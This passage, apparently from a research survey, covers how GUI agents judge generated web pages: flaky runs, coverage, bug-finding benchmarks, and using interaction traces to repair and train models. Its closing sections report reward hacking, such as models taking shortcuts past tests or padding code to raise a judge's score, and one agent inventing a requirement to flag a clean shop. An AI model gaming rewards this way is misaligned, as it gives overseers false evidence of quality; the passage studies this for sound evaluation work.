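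An evaluator shouldn't discard all of this variation as noise. If a page loses one booking in five in testing because it handles slow replies badly, some of its users will lose bookings too, so the failure rate is part of the page's quality. Other variation doesn't come from a fault. For example, shuffling the deck can make two equally good card games look different.

### Faults in the harness

In the 2021 study, the most common cause of flaky tests was acting before the page was ready, which accounted for 45% of all the flaky tests and 52% of those on the web. One test waited until a button was displayed, then tried to click it while a dialog's grey background still covered it.

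Waiting for a particular page element does not always prevent flaky results. Of the 49 flaky tests classified in *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023), 34 waited for a page element and 15 for a fixed amount of time.

Runs can also disagree because data is left over from an earlier session or because the software around the page has changed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) found 28 tests that failed when only the operating system, the browser or the version of Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) changed. Two pages being compared should therefore run in identical set-ups.

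Harnesses for agents also have faults. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications that let a model operate an interface. Some harnesses gave the model an outdated screenshot, and some reported success before the interface had changed. In one case, an agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked "Send", but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. In 119 of the failures, the application did the wrong thing without stopping or reporting an error.

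### Agents that act differently each time

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Some of the variation arises because language models choose each word partly at random. Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes it always choose the most likely word. This raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, the agent that Li and colleagues used, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Giving the agent one fixed plan for every run didn't reliably help either. A small change on the screen can still make a deterministic agent act differently,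 and if its usual approach is bad, it will fail every time.

Rewriting the tasks to state exactly what counted as success helped more, raising the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%. A vague test case such as "check that booking works" probably adds flakiness too, because the agent can interpret it differently on each run.

Agents also misread screens. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions that at least one model had previously got wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with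 text. An agent that miscounts mugs could also miscount the items in a shopping basket, although the benchmark doesn't involve operating software.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on web and phone tasks, both in a clean version and in versions with 42 kinds of everyday disturbance, such as pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. Each agent tried each version three times and passed if it succeeded once, so the pass rates leave out many single runs that failed. The disturbances cut pass rates by 13.8% to 78.6% relative to the clean version, depending on the agent. Delays and interruptions reduced pass rates the most, by 35.3%, while changes in appearance reduced them by 16.0%.

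The agents' routes changed as well. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn the clean run's steps into the disturbed run's, then divided by the number of steps in the clean run. The average was 0.81 even when both runs succeeded. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation, since two clean runs can also take different routes. Either way, a judge may see very different traces from pages that work equally well.

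### How each cause appears in a log

| Cause | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Interface: random content or a timer | The same actions hit the same controls at the same times, but the screens differ |
| Interface: slow or failing server | A request has a late reply, an error or no reply |
| Harness: acted too early | The click comes before the control is enabled or uncovered |
| Harness: leftover data | The first screenshots already differ, for example in the list of free times |
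| Harness: outdated screenshot | The image is older than the latest change to the page |
| Agent: misclick | The coordinates fall outside the intended control |
| Agent: misread screen | The expected result is visible, but the verdict is "fail" |
| Agent: different plan | The screens match until the agent chooses a different action |

An evaluator needs detailed records to tell why repeated runs disagree. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests written for Cypress and Playwright. The test code and the log from the automated run were enough to identify a cause for only 36 of them, or 42%. An interactive judge should log click coordinates, network requests, and timestamps, which reveal early clicks and outdated screenshots.

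### When the agent's failure looks like a broken feature

An agent usually marks a feature as broken because the expected result didn't appear, but the result is also missing if the agent clicked in the wrong place, gave up early or never found the control.

Li and colleagues compared an agent with code readers on WebDevJudge-Unit, a test set of 502 tasks. Precision here is the share of "pass" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of working features that the judge passed.

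| Judge | Evidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Operating the page | 82.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 69.6% | 93.5% |

The agent's "pass" verdicts were the most trustworthy because it had usually seen the feature work. Its "fail" verdicts were weaker evidence, since 83 of them (31%) were for features that worked.

The share of "fail" verdicts that are wrong depends on how many features are broken. In WebDevJudge-Unit, 44% of the tasks were impossible. If the same agent tested pages on which 90% of features worked, about 77% of its "fail" verdicts would be wrong. Newer agents make fewer mistakes than this 2025 model, but the pages they test also have fewer faults, so an evaluator still can't assume that a failed test means a broken feature.

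### Two calculations

Small errors add up over a long session. If a task has 30 necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability 0.98, the probability that the whole run succeeds is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

An agent that fails only one step in fifty would therefore report a working feature as broken in 45% of runs. For 90% of runs to succeed, the agent would need to complete each step about 99.65% of the time. If it always noticed a failed step and had one independent retry, almost 99% of runs would succeed.

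The second calculation concerns pairs. Suppose two equally good pages each have 10 working features, and the agent independently confirms each feature with probability 0.7, close to the recall of UI-TARS-1.5. The pages tie only if the agent confirms the same number on both:

P(tie) = Σ [ C(10, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ ]² ≈ 0.19, summing over k from 0 to 10

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of 10. About 81% of such comparisons produce a false preference, and 46% produce a lead of two or more features. If the chance of confirming each feature were 0.95, about 54% of comparisons would still produce a false preference.

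An evaluation can also miss a real difference between two pages. If one feature on the second page is broken and the agent never passes it by mistake, then at a confirmation rate of 0.7 the better page wins 54% of the time, the two tie 19% of the time, and the faulty page wins 27% of the time.

### Remedies and their limits

Resetting the page and its data before each run removes state left by earlier runs, but a badly timed reset can cause new failures. Romano and colleagues describe a project where resetting the test server between tests made the tests less stable, because requests from the previous test were still running. A reset should wait for the old session to finish.

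A fixed seed makes a program's random numbers repeatable, so a card game deals the same hand each time. This works only while the page draws random numbers in the same order, and a different click can change everything that follows. A single seed can also hide faults. In one project in the 2021 study, tests failed only when a random name contained a space, so a seed that never produced such a name would have hidden the problem. Using the same small set of seeds for both pages is safer than using one.

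Waiting for a condition works only if the condition matches the next action. Before a click, the control should be visible, enabled and not covered by another element. Every wait also needs a time limit, and a slow but working page may exceed it.

A controlled clock deals with timing more thoroughly. The harness that Chi and colleagues built freezes games between actions by replacing the browser's timers, animation frames and clock with versions it can pause. A wait or a held key moves the game forward by the requested time, up to a limit, and the clock advances in small increments so that animations still run. But this clock doesn't control random numbers or a remote server. Chi and colleagues also run their other applications in real time, letting each one settle after an action.

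Checking every step can catch an error before it affects later steps. In *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, Salva and Taguelmimt (2025) use separate agents to verify that each step of a written test has worked before the next begins. These agents can also misread the screen, so the checks reduce false failures but don't eliminate them.

An "uncertain" verdict keeps incomplete runs separate from failed features. *ARIA* (2026), a system for testing car infotainment screens, repeated six scenarios five times each. Whenever a scenario reached a verdict, it was the same across runs. The variation came from runs that ended in an error, such as reaching a step limit. Counting those runs as failures would have made the system's judgments of the same screen look inconsistent. However, an agent that confidently misreads a screen won't report uncertainty.

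Replaying the failing steps from a clean start can show whether a failure is repeatable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that this requires controlling or recording the random parts of a run, which current testing tools support poorly. The replay also has to suit the suspected cause. Repeating a click at the same coordinates tests the page and the harness, but if the agent misclicked, the replay will miss the button again. To check for a misclick, a person or a different agent should find the button without using the recorded coordinates.

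### What repetition can and cannot fix

Repeating an evaluation helps when errors vary between runs, but the evaluator needs a rule for combining the results. The table starts from the agent's results on WebDevJudge-Unit and assumes that the agent's errors are independent across runs.

| Rule for passing a feature | Working features passed | Broken features passed |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 19% |
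| At least one pass in three runs | 97% | 47% |
| At least two passes in three runs | 79% | 9% |
| Three passes in three runs | 35% | 1% |

Accepting a feature if any run passes recovers most of the working features but also accepts nearly half of the broken ones. A majority vote improves both figures, though it still rejects a fifth of the working features.

If the agent makes the same mistakes every time, all four rules give 70% and 19%. Real agents fall in between. In the OSWorld experiment, about 22% of tasks failed in all ten runs, which would almost never happen if every task had the same moderate chance of success. Harness faults can be just as persistent. Shao and colleagues excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment, so many of the 335 they counted would probably recur if the test were repeated.

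Repetition can strengthen a false preference. Suppose two booking pages work equally well, but the agent succeeds in 95% of runs with one page's plain date field and 60% with the other's calendar. With one run each, the page with the plain field wins 38% of comparisons, and most of the rest are ties. With ten runs each, it wins about 96%. The extra runs measure the agent's difficulty with calendars more precisely, but the evaluator may mistake that difficulty for a difference in quality. A different agent, a different way of controlling the page or a human check is more likely to expose the error than more repeats. Repeats also can't reveal a fault on a screen that no session opens.

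### Reporting repeated runs

A report should give more than the best run or the average. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use a measure called Pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With four successes in five runs, Pass^1 is 0.8, Pass^2 is 0.6 and Pass^3 is 0.4. Pass@k is instead the probability of at least one success in k runs. It rises as k increases, while Pass^k falls, so a report that gives only Pass@k can make an unreliable agent look good.

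McNemar's test compares two set-ups, such as one with a controlled clock and one without, by counting the tasks whose reliability changed. If b tasks became fully reliable and c stopped being so, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above about 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 improvements and 12 losses, the statistic is 324/42, or about 7.7. A report on a pairwise judge should also give the share of pairs whose winner changed between runs and the share of uncertain verdicts.

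Each extra run takes as many resources as the first, so the number of runs should depend on what the evaluation is for. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in one agent's scores, and differences between runs of the same task for 22%. With that split, running 300 tasks once each would estimate the average score with a standard error of about 0.025, compared with 0.040 for running 100 tasks three times each. An evaluator who wants an average should test more pairs. Repeated runs are more useful when the result for a particular pair matters, as when a developer is choosing between two pages or investigating a failed test.

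## How much of an interface a session reaches

Repeating a test gives more evidence about the screens it opens but none about the rest. If an agent never presses "Back" on the booking page, its trace can't show whether the form keeps the date. Coverage is the share of an interface that a test reaches. The same set of tests can score almost 90% on one measure of coverage and under 1% on another.

### Five measures of coverage

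In 2001, Memon, Soffa and Pollack, in *Coverage Criteria for GUI Testing*, defined coverage by events, such as opening a menu or pressing a button. For sequences of n events,

coverage = distinct sequences of n events in the tests / all possible sequences of n events

Event-sequence coverage is the share of possible sequences of n consecutive events that the tests perform at least once. With n = 1, it is the share of individual events. With n = 2, it is the share of pairs in which the second event can come straight after the first. Larger values of n test whether an event still works after a longer series of earlier events.

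Evaluators can also count states, requirements or code.

| What to count | Coverage is the share of | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Controls that the tests operate at least once | Faults that need a particular entry or order |
| Action sequences | Possible sequences of n actions that the tests perform | Faults that need a longer sequence or a particular entry |
| States | Known states that the tests visit | States nobody has listed, and actions not tried in the states visited |
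| Requirements | Listed requirements that the tests check | Faults in anything not on the list |
| Code | Program statements that the tests run | Code that should exist but doesn't, and faults that depend on order |

Full code coverage would not expose the missing date check or the dead "Confirm" button on page B. Both faults come from absent code, so a session could run every statement in the page's code without entering a past date or pressing "Confirm".

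Code coverage can also be high even when tests are short. Memon and colleagues tested their own version of WordPad, Microsoft's simple word processor. Performing each event on its own ran almost 92% of the program's statements, and sequences of two and three events added only about 5%. But the "Find Next" command becomes available only after six other events, so short tests could miss a bug in it.

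A session can visit a state without testing every action available in it. Hong, Zhang and colleagues describe a generated shooting game with a three-second countdown between waves of enemies. Pausing during the countdown doesn't stop it, and the pause screen then stays up. A tester who watches the countdown but pauses only at other times would miss this fault.

A list of requirements can come from users as well as from the original request. *Towards Comprehensive Mobile Application Testing for User-centric Feature Coverage* (2026) compares what testing agents cover with the features mentioned in 5,000 reviews of 10 popular apps. The most common failures involved features that an agent can check only by leaving the app, returning, and comparing its state before and after. An agent has to do this to check, for example, whether playback progress resets when the app closes. The reload test on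 the booking page requires the same comparison.

### How quickly action sequences multiply

If a page has 12 controls that a user can press in any order, there are 12⁴ = 20,736 possible sequences of four actions. A 30-step session contains 30 − 4 + 1 = 27 runs of four consecutive actions, so it covers at most 27 of the 20,736, or about 0.13%. Even if no sequence repeated, covering them all would take 768 sessions.

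The same growth appears in real software. The main window of the WordPad version has 56 events. Memon and colleagues generated 500 test cases from 72 common tasks, such as changing a font, and measured how much of the program the tests covered.

| Sequence length | If any event could follow any other | Allowed by the program's menus | Covered by the 500 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 88% |
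| 2 | 3,136 | 791 | 41% |
| 3 | 175,616 | 14,354 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 9,834,496 | 255,720 | 0.36% |

The tests never used events such as "Cancel" because cancelling didn't help complete any task. A GUI agent that works through a list of tasks may also miss these events, which real users trigger when they change their minds.

### Why the count exaggerates the problem

Many of these sequences can't happen. WordPad's menus allow only 2.6% of the four-event sequences that simple multiplication gives. In another experiment, Memon and colleagues tried to run 21,659 sequences and found that a further 19.3% were impossible, just as "Paste" is when the user has copied nothing.

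Many others lead to equivalent states. If the 12 controls are independent on-off switches, the result depends only on which switches the user pressed an odd number of times. After four presses, that can be none, two or four of them:

C(12, 0) + C(12, 2) + C(12, 4) = 1 + 66 + 495 = 562

The 20,736 sequences therefore end in only 562 different states. If the controls are tabs that each open a fixed panel, the sequences end in 12. On a booking form, a patient can fill in four fields in 24 different orders, and on a well-made page every order gives the same result.

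A tester has to assume that the order of actions doesn't matter, which can be wrong. *GUI Interaction Testing* (Yuan, Cohen and Memon, 2011) describes a bug in FreeMind, a mind-mapping program. The program fails if the user turns a node into a cloud, adds a child node and then adds a parent node. It also fails if the user swaps the first two actions, but not if the cloud comes last. Pressing "Undo" just before adding the parent also hides the bug. Testing only the pair "add child, add parent" would miss it.

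Yuan and colleagues use covering arrays to sample longer sequences. A covering array is a set of sequences in which every ordered pair of events appears in every pair of positions. With three events and sequences of length four, a covering array can have 9 tests, while testing every sequence would take 81. With 12 controls and the same length, 144 tests are enough, compared with 20,736. Those 144 tests still require 576 actions, or about twenty 30-step sessions. They are also guaranteed to cover only pairs, so they may miss a fault that needs three events.

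The number of sequences also doesn't depend on what the user types. Entering yesterday's date and entering tomorrow's both count as using the date field, so a test could cover every possible sequence on page B without ever entering an invalid date.

Measuring coverage by states avoids counting equivalent sequences separately, but it requires a rule for deciding when two pages are the same. According to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing*, the tester wastes time on repeated tests if the rule treats equivalent pages as different, and skips tests it needs if the rule merges pages that work differently.

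*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) removes scripts and styling from each page, replaces timestamps and clock times with fixed text, and merges pages that are then identical. This stops a ticking clock from creating a new state every second. On a booking page, it could also merge a confirmation for 10:00 with one that wrongly shows 11:00. The judge would then have to notice the difference in the original screenshots.

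### Pointing the agent at code that hasn't run

*WebCraftBench* also uses code coverage during the session. It adds a counter to every JavaScript statement in a generated application to track which code runs as an agent explores. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what the agent should try. The session ends after 100 steps, or earlier if the agent decides it has finished. The exploring agent never sees the code or the list of requirements used for scoring, so the list doesn't limit what it tries.

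This guidance increased coverage in experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues. Their full method agreed with human preferences on 85.3% of 197 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That result also depends on separate scores for appearance, usability and requirements, so it doesn't show how much the guidance contributed. The comparisons came from an internal version of Code Arena at Tencent and may have been easier than those on which Chi and colleagues' judges reached about 70% agreement.

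*ResTest* (2025) uses a similar idea to plan new tests. It gives a language model the names of functions that haven't run, because those names usually describe what the functions do. Neither system can identify missing code. If page B has no code for "Confirm", a coverage report won't show that it still needs to be pressed.

A test with higher coverage doesn't necessarily find more faults. Liu, Yang and colleagues compared five automated testing tools and found no strong correlation between code coverage and the ability to reveal failures. No type of tool was best at all three of code coverage, state coverage and finding failures. Coverage is therefore more useful for finding what a session missed than for deciding whether its verdict is right.

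### CATTest: finding faults that nobody has listed

Hong, Zhang and colleagues built CATTest, published in September 2026, to measure how many faults an agent finds when nobody tells it what to look for. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the benchmark's 102 web applications from long, detailed prompts, and the faults are its own coding mistakes.

To build the list of known bugs, people first used the applications and manually reproduced each fault they found. Claude Opus 4.6 helped them look for the cause in the source code. Eight models then searched the same applications with CATJudge, the testing system described earlier, and found many bugs that people had missed. The team repeated the process until every new report was wrong or a duplicate. When it was unclear whether something was a bug, they clarified the documentation or changed the application. The final list has 190 bugs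 in 79 applications, and the other 23 applications have no known bugs.

Combining people and models probably gives a more complete list of bugs than either could alone, but the list still omits any bug that all of them missed. An agent's recall on this list is therefore likely to be higher than its recall of all bugs. The eight models may also have an advantage because the list includes bugs they found themselves. Measured precision can be too low, because a real but unlisted bug counts as a false report. *GUITestScape* tries to avoid this with a judge that can also assess defects outside a fixed list.

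Each agent receives a document describing the application's features and controls and has up to 250 turns. Hong, Zhang and colleagues calculate recall and precision for each application on a scale of 0 to 100, then average them. For an application with no known bugs, an agent scores 100 on both measures if it reports no bugs and 0 if it reports any.

Of the 17 models, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best recall score, at 42.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best precision score, at 48.6. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that never reported a bug would score 22.5 on both measures by being right about the 23 clean applications. Five models scored below 22.5 on recall.

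The table compares three ways for Claude models to search for bugs. In the first two, Claude Opus 4.7 controls a browser. In the third, code review, Claude Code reads the source without opening the application. The last three columns follow from the published rates, assuming that an agent passed an application only when it reported no bugs.

| Method | Recall score | Precision score | Faulty apps flagged, of 79 | Clean apps flagged, of 23 | Average share of bugs found in faulty apps |
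|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser code | 42.6 | 38.3 | 74 | 12 | 41% |
| Mouse and keyboard | 32.9 | 27.8 | 75 | 14 | 31% |
| Code review | 35.9 | 10.6 | 78 | 23 | 46% |

Code review found at least as many real bugs as browser code did. Its recall score is lower because it reported bugs in all 23 clean applications. Only about a tenth of its reports matched a known bug, so someone would have to check many false alarms. Code review can reach every part of an application, but it often can't show whether a suspected fault affects the user.

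Mouse control found fewer bugs because the model had trouble locating elements on the screen. When Hong, Zhang and colleagues ran the browser-code version five times, its recall averaged 40.6 with a standard deviation of 2.2. The gap between browser code and mouse control is much larger than this variation between runs, but the difference between browser code and code review in faulty applications could be due to chance.

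Recall also depends heavily on the document. Without it, the score with browser code fell to 27.2. A user's one-line request contains much less information than the document, so agents testing ordinary generated pages may find fewer faults than they do in CATTest, unless the coding model also writes a guide.

### Why flagging an app is easier than finding its faults

An agent correctly flags a faulty application if it reports at least one bug, even if that report is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 98.6% of the faulty applications it tested, but its recall score was only 37.7. Flagging every application without opening it would give the right verdict on 77.5% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right verdict on 83.3%, and GPT-5.5 on 76.5%.

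The faulty applications have an average of 2.4 known bugs. If an agent has a 41% chance of finding each bug independently, it will find at least one in 65% of applications with two bugs and 79% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 94% of the faulty applications, so some of its correct flags probably came from reports that matched no known bug.

An agent can use many controls and still miss most of the faults. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 ran 32 scripts on FlowWeave, a diagram editor with four known bugs, but made only four true drag gestures, all inside the drawing area. It never released a node over the side panel, which would have left the node stuck to the cursor. It also missed that a single click doesn't select a node. Instead, it reported that "Delete Node" was broken, although the command works on a node selected by drawing a box around it.

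An agent can flag a problem wrongly because it has invented a requirement. When testing a gardening shop with no known bugs, the agent reported that the basket still showed seven items on the order confirmation page. It kept the report even though the next click emptied the basket and the documentation didn't require this to happen sooner. An invented rule like this could decide the result of a comparison between two shops.

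### Reaching a fault without recognising it

The newest models in CATTest's results are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related task in October 2026. It used 200 open-source web applications, each with one real bug that a developer later fixed. An agent received the source code, the running application and a request that named only a general area, such as board sharing. The agent had to find and repair the bug.

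Grok 4.6 scored highest, at 59.0%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both reached 56.5%. These figures aren't comparable with CATTest's recall scores, because the agents could read the code and had to fix the bug as well as find it. But they show that newer models still miss many faults that appear only in use.

Yao and colleagues also found that, on average, agents reached the feature containing the bug in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. Some never performed the action that triggered the bug, and others saw the result but didn't recognise it as a fault.

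In Focalboard, a project planning tool, a bug keeps a shared board from ever appearing in the recipient's sidebar. Seeing the bug takes nine steps and two accounts. All four agents whose runs the researchers examined saw the empty sidebar, but only two treated it as a bug. Claude Opus 5 concluded from the existing tests, which didn't require the sidebar to change, that the behavior was intended. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment.

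More activity didn't reliably improve results. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 517 browser actions per task but passed only 28.0% of tasks. When three agents had 20, 40, 60 or 80 minutes on the same 40 tasks, their results improved up to 40 minutes but not beyond. A long session is therefore weak evidence that an agent has tested a page thoroughly.

Telling agents what to look for made much more difference. When Yao and colleagues described the bug and the expected behaviour, all five agents they tested passed at least 96% of the tasks, up from between 35.0% and 51.5% without the description.

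### Checking listed requirements

Chi and colleagues also tested agents with and without a list of requirements. They used ArenaWebdevCorrectness, a set of 412 requirements for 222 game versions, which they built from users' complaints. The table shows how often an agent labelled the listed requirements correctly when it could only inspect the code and when it could also play the game.

| Requirements | Code only | Code and play |
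|---|---|---|
| Broken (323) | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working (89) | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Plain average of the two rows | 77.0% | 81.6% |
| Average weighted by number of requirements | about 69% | about 76% |

The headline rise from 77.0% to 81.6% matches the plain average of accuracy on the two classes. Weighting by the number of requirements gives lower figures because most of the requirements are broken, and those are harder to label correctly. The plain average is the better summary here because a judge that always answered "broken" would be right on 78% of the 412 requirements without looking at any game, but its plain average would be only 50%.

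Playing the game helped the agent identify about 26 more broken requirements, but only about one more working requirement. This fits the weakness found in WebDevJudge-Unit, where code readers often assumed that relevant-looking code worked. When they could play, stronger models also identified more of the broken requirements: 65.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 68.0% for Terra and 71.1% for Sol.

Even Sol missed 29% of the faults when given a list of exactly what to check, and finding faults without a list was even harder. Yet users had complained about all of these faults, so people do notice them in ordinary play.

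### Unequal coverage can reverse a comparison

When a judge counts faults, the page that the agent explores more thoroughly tends to look worse. Suppose two online shops have 20 features each, with two broken in the first shop and four in the second. An agent tests 16 features in the first shop but only 6 in the second, perhaps because it finds the second shop's menus hard to use. If it's equally likely to reach any feature, it will find an average of 1.6 faults in the first shop and 1.2 in the second, so the better shop appears to have more faults. The agent will find no faults in the second shop about 21% of the time.

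Counting working features instead reverses the bias. The agent would confirm an average of 14.4 working features in the first shop and 4.8 in the second, which greatly exaggerates the difference. The share of tested features that fail, on average 10% and 20%, is a fairer measure, but it is reliable only if the features the agent reached are typical. Faults that appear only after many steps are harder to find, so the less explored shop may still look too good.

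Giving the agent the same number of steps on both pages removes one source of bias, and Chi and colleagues also tell their agent not to finish while any feature remains untried. But the agent may still cover less of one page than the other. If a booking takes 5 actions on one page and 11 on another, an agent with 30 steps has 25 left on the first and 19 on the second. A page with more features also needs more steps, so the same number may cover all of a simple page but only half of a complex one.

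Giving the agent the same task list for both pages allows a more direct comparison. It can then explore each page freely for an equal number of extra steps. If it finds a fault on one page this way, it should try the same thing on the other. For example, if page B accepts yesterday's date, the agent should enter yesterday's date on page A before the judge compares them.

The judge also needs to know what the agent didn't reach. A report on the booking pages might look like this:

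| Task | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a past date | Passed | Failed |
| Keep the date after "Back" | Not reached, step limit | Failed |
| Confirm a booking | Passed | Failed |
| Keep the booking after a reload | Passed | Blocked by "Confirm" |

"Not reached" gives no information about page A's quality, so the evaluator should rerun that task before counting page B's failure as a difference between the pages. "Blocked" is evidence against page B, because the broken button would stop users too. Neither label means that the agent tested a feature and found it broken. Treating all three outcomes alike would penalise a page for the agent's limits, as false failures do.

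Evaluations still rarely report how much of an application they tested. Liu, Zou and colleagues compared *WebCraftBench* with 15 other benchmarks and public contests for generated web applications, and found that none of the others measured this. For a pair of pages, an evaluator can report the tasks attempted, the steps used, why each session ended and, where the source is available, the share of code that ran. Code coverage percentages can mislead when the pages differ in size, since 90% of a small page's code may include fewer features than 60% of a large one's.

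## Using interaction evidence to repair and train

A record of what failed when an interface was used can help improve the interface as well as judge it. A coding agent can read the record and repair the page, or a developer can train a model to write pages that score well. In both cases, the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones, determine which pages are kept.

### Why selection magnifies a judge's mistakes

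Suppose 5% of the booking pages a model writes have a dead "Confirm" button but still get the judge's top score, perhaps because the button changes colour when pressed. An evaluator who scores one page has a 5% chance of being misled, but a developer who generates 16 pages and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of having at least one such page in the batch. If no working page scores as high, the developer will keep a broken one. Training on the judge's scores also makes the model more likely to write such pages.

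In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team treats every test, rubric and reward model as a proxy for what the user wants. A model can raise its score by serving the user better or by reward hacking, which means exploiting the places where the proxy differs from what the user wants. Reward hacking requires no plan to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

Models can pass even executable tests by taking shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. On three benchmarks of ordinary programming tasks, 28.6% of a Qwen model's attempts passed the tests but triggered a monitor for such shortcuts. After the Qwen Team penalised these shortcuts during training, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while passes without shortcuts declined.

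### Repairing broken games

Chi and colleagues tested repair on the games in their correctness dataset that had broken requirements. GPT 5.6 Luna received the broken requirements for each game and spent five rounds trying to fix them and checking its own work. In one version of the test, it checked by playing the game and reading the code, and in the other it only read the code. The stronger GPT 5.6 Sol then judged which repairs had worked.

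Luna repaired 75.5% of the requirements when it played the games, compared with 55.4% when it worked from code alone. It was already ahead with play after the first round. Luna's count of successful repairs was also closer to Sol's when it had played the games, which suggests it counted fewer failed repairs as successes.

A model gave the final verdicts, so the percentages are less certain than the difference between them. Sol missed 29% of the broken requirements in the original games, and it probably also accepted some repairs that don't work. A game that passed when one GPT model played it might also be more likely to pass when a related model does. But the interactive version still did better when Sol judged from the code alone, so a shared way of playing can't fully explain its lead.

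The results also depend on having a list of faults to fix. The score covers only the requirements on that list, so it would not drop if a repair broke some other part of the game.

### Training with a reward that never sees the code

Chi and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B to write websites. One version used a reward model that scored only interaction traces, and another used one that scored only code. Both versions received the same fixed penalties for failures, from −3.5 for a site that didn't render to −5 for submitting no build.

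| Result on 600 test requests | Code-only reward | Interaction-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that failed to build | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| Length of code | Baseline | 35.7% shorter |

The gap in build failures is about three and a half times its standard error, so the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs might explain it, because the published configuration lists a single random seed. Longer code also has more places for a build error, which may account for part of the gap.

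As expected, each model scored higher than the other on the reward it was trained with. Chi and colleagues describe the two models as comparable in quality, so the reasons to prefer the interaction reward are shorter code and more reliable builds.

The interaction-trained model's reported win rate was 6.7 points higher than the untrained model's, according to an internal rubric-based judge that Arena had calibrated to its own votes. By Arena's calibration, this difference corresponds to more than 50 points on its leaderboard. The comparison includes only sites that built and rendered, so Chi and colleagues argue that it understates the benefit. That would be true if training also made builds more reliable.

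Chi and colleagues collected the training traces by random clicking, so they left out games, even though traces are especially useful for judging them. Using a capable agent instead might provide a better reward, but it would cost much more. It might also give the model a new target to exploit, and this experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### Planned actions and the problem of longer code

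The Qwen Team's system for judging web pages first turns the request into two checklists, one of critical requirements and one of details. It then plans all its actions before carrying out any of them. While Playwright carries out the plan, the system records the screen, changes to the page's structure and any error messages. A judge then scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklists.

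*The Verification Horizon* compares this judge with two static ones as a reward for reinforcement learning. Under the static judges, the model learned to raise its reward by writing ever longer styling code and scripts. Under the interactive judge, the length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The paper attributes this to scoring what the page does when it runs. But the interactive judge also reads the source, so long code could still raise the score. Chi and colleagues' trace-only reward avoids this problem, because extra code can affect the score only by changing what appears on screen.

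The Qwen Team also used the judge to choose training examples. For each request, a model wrote four pages, the judge picked the best, and the model trained on the chosen pages. Its score rose from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark with human evaluators, and from 1509 to 1545 on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark. The human result is better evidence because the paper's reliability tests on QwenWebBench use the same interactive judge.

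Neither result shows how much the judge's choices helped, because each compares the trained model with the model before any of this training. A separate experiment, on writing whole code repositories, also trained a model on randomly selected attempts as a control. That raised the score from 11.4 to 21.6, while training on the same number of attempts chosen by an evaluator raised it to 23.5. Most of the gain in that experiment came from the additional training, and selection added about two points.

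### Rewarding appearance and function together

A reward for working controls alone gives a model no reason to keep a page attractive. *WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by scoring both appearance and function. After each round of coding, a vision model rates a screenshot of the landing page and suggests improvements. Once the page looks satisfactory, a GUI agent tests its functions and the system scores the result. The coding model can revise the site for up to 20 rounds, returning to an earlier version after five failed rounds in a row. The system finally keeps the version with the best test score, using appearance to break ties.

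Adding these parts one at a time shows what each contributes. The figures are accuracy on *WebGen-Bench* and an appearance score out of five.

| Feedback to the coding model | Accuracy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| Plus screenshots | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| Plus tests by a GUI agent | 49.9% | 3.4 |
| Plus returning to earlier versions | 51.2% | 3.7 |
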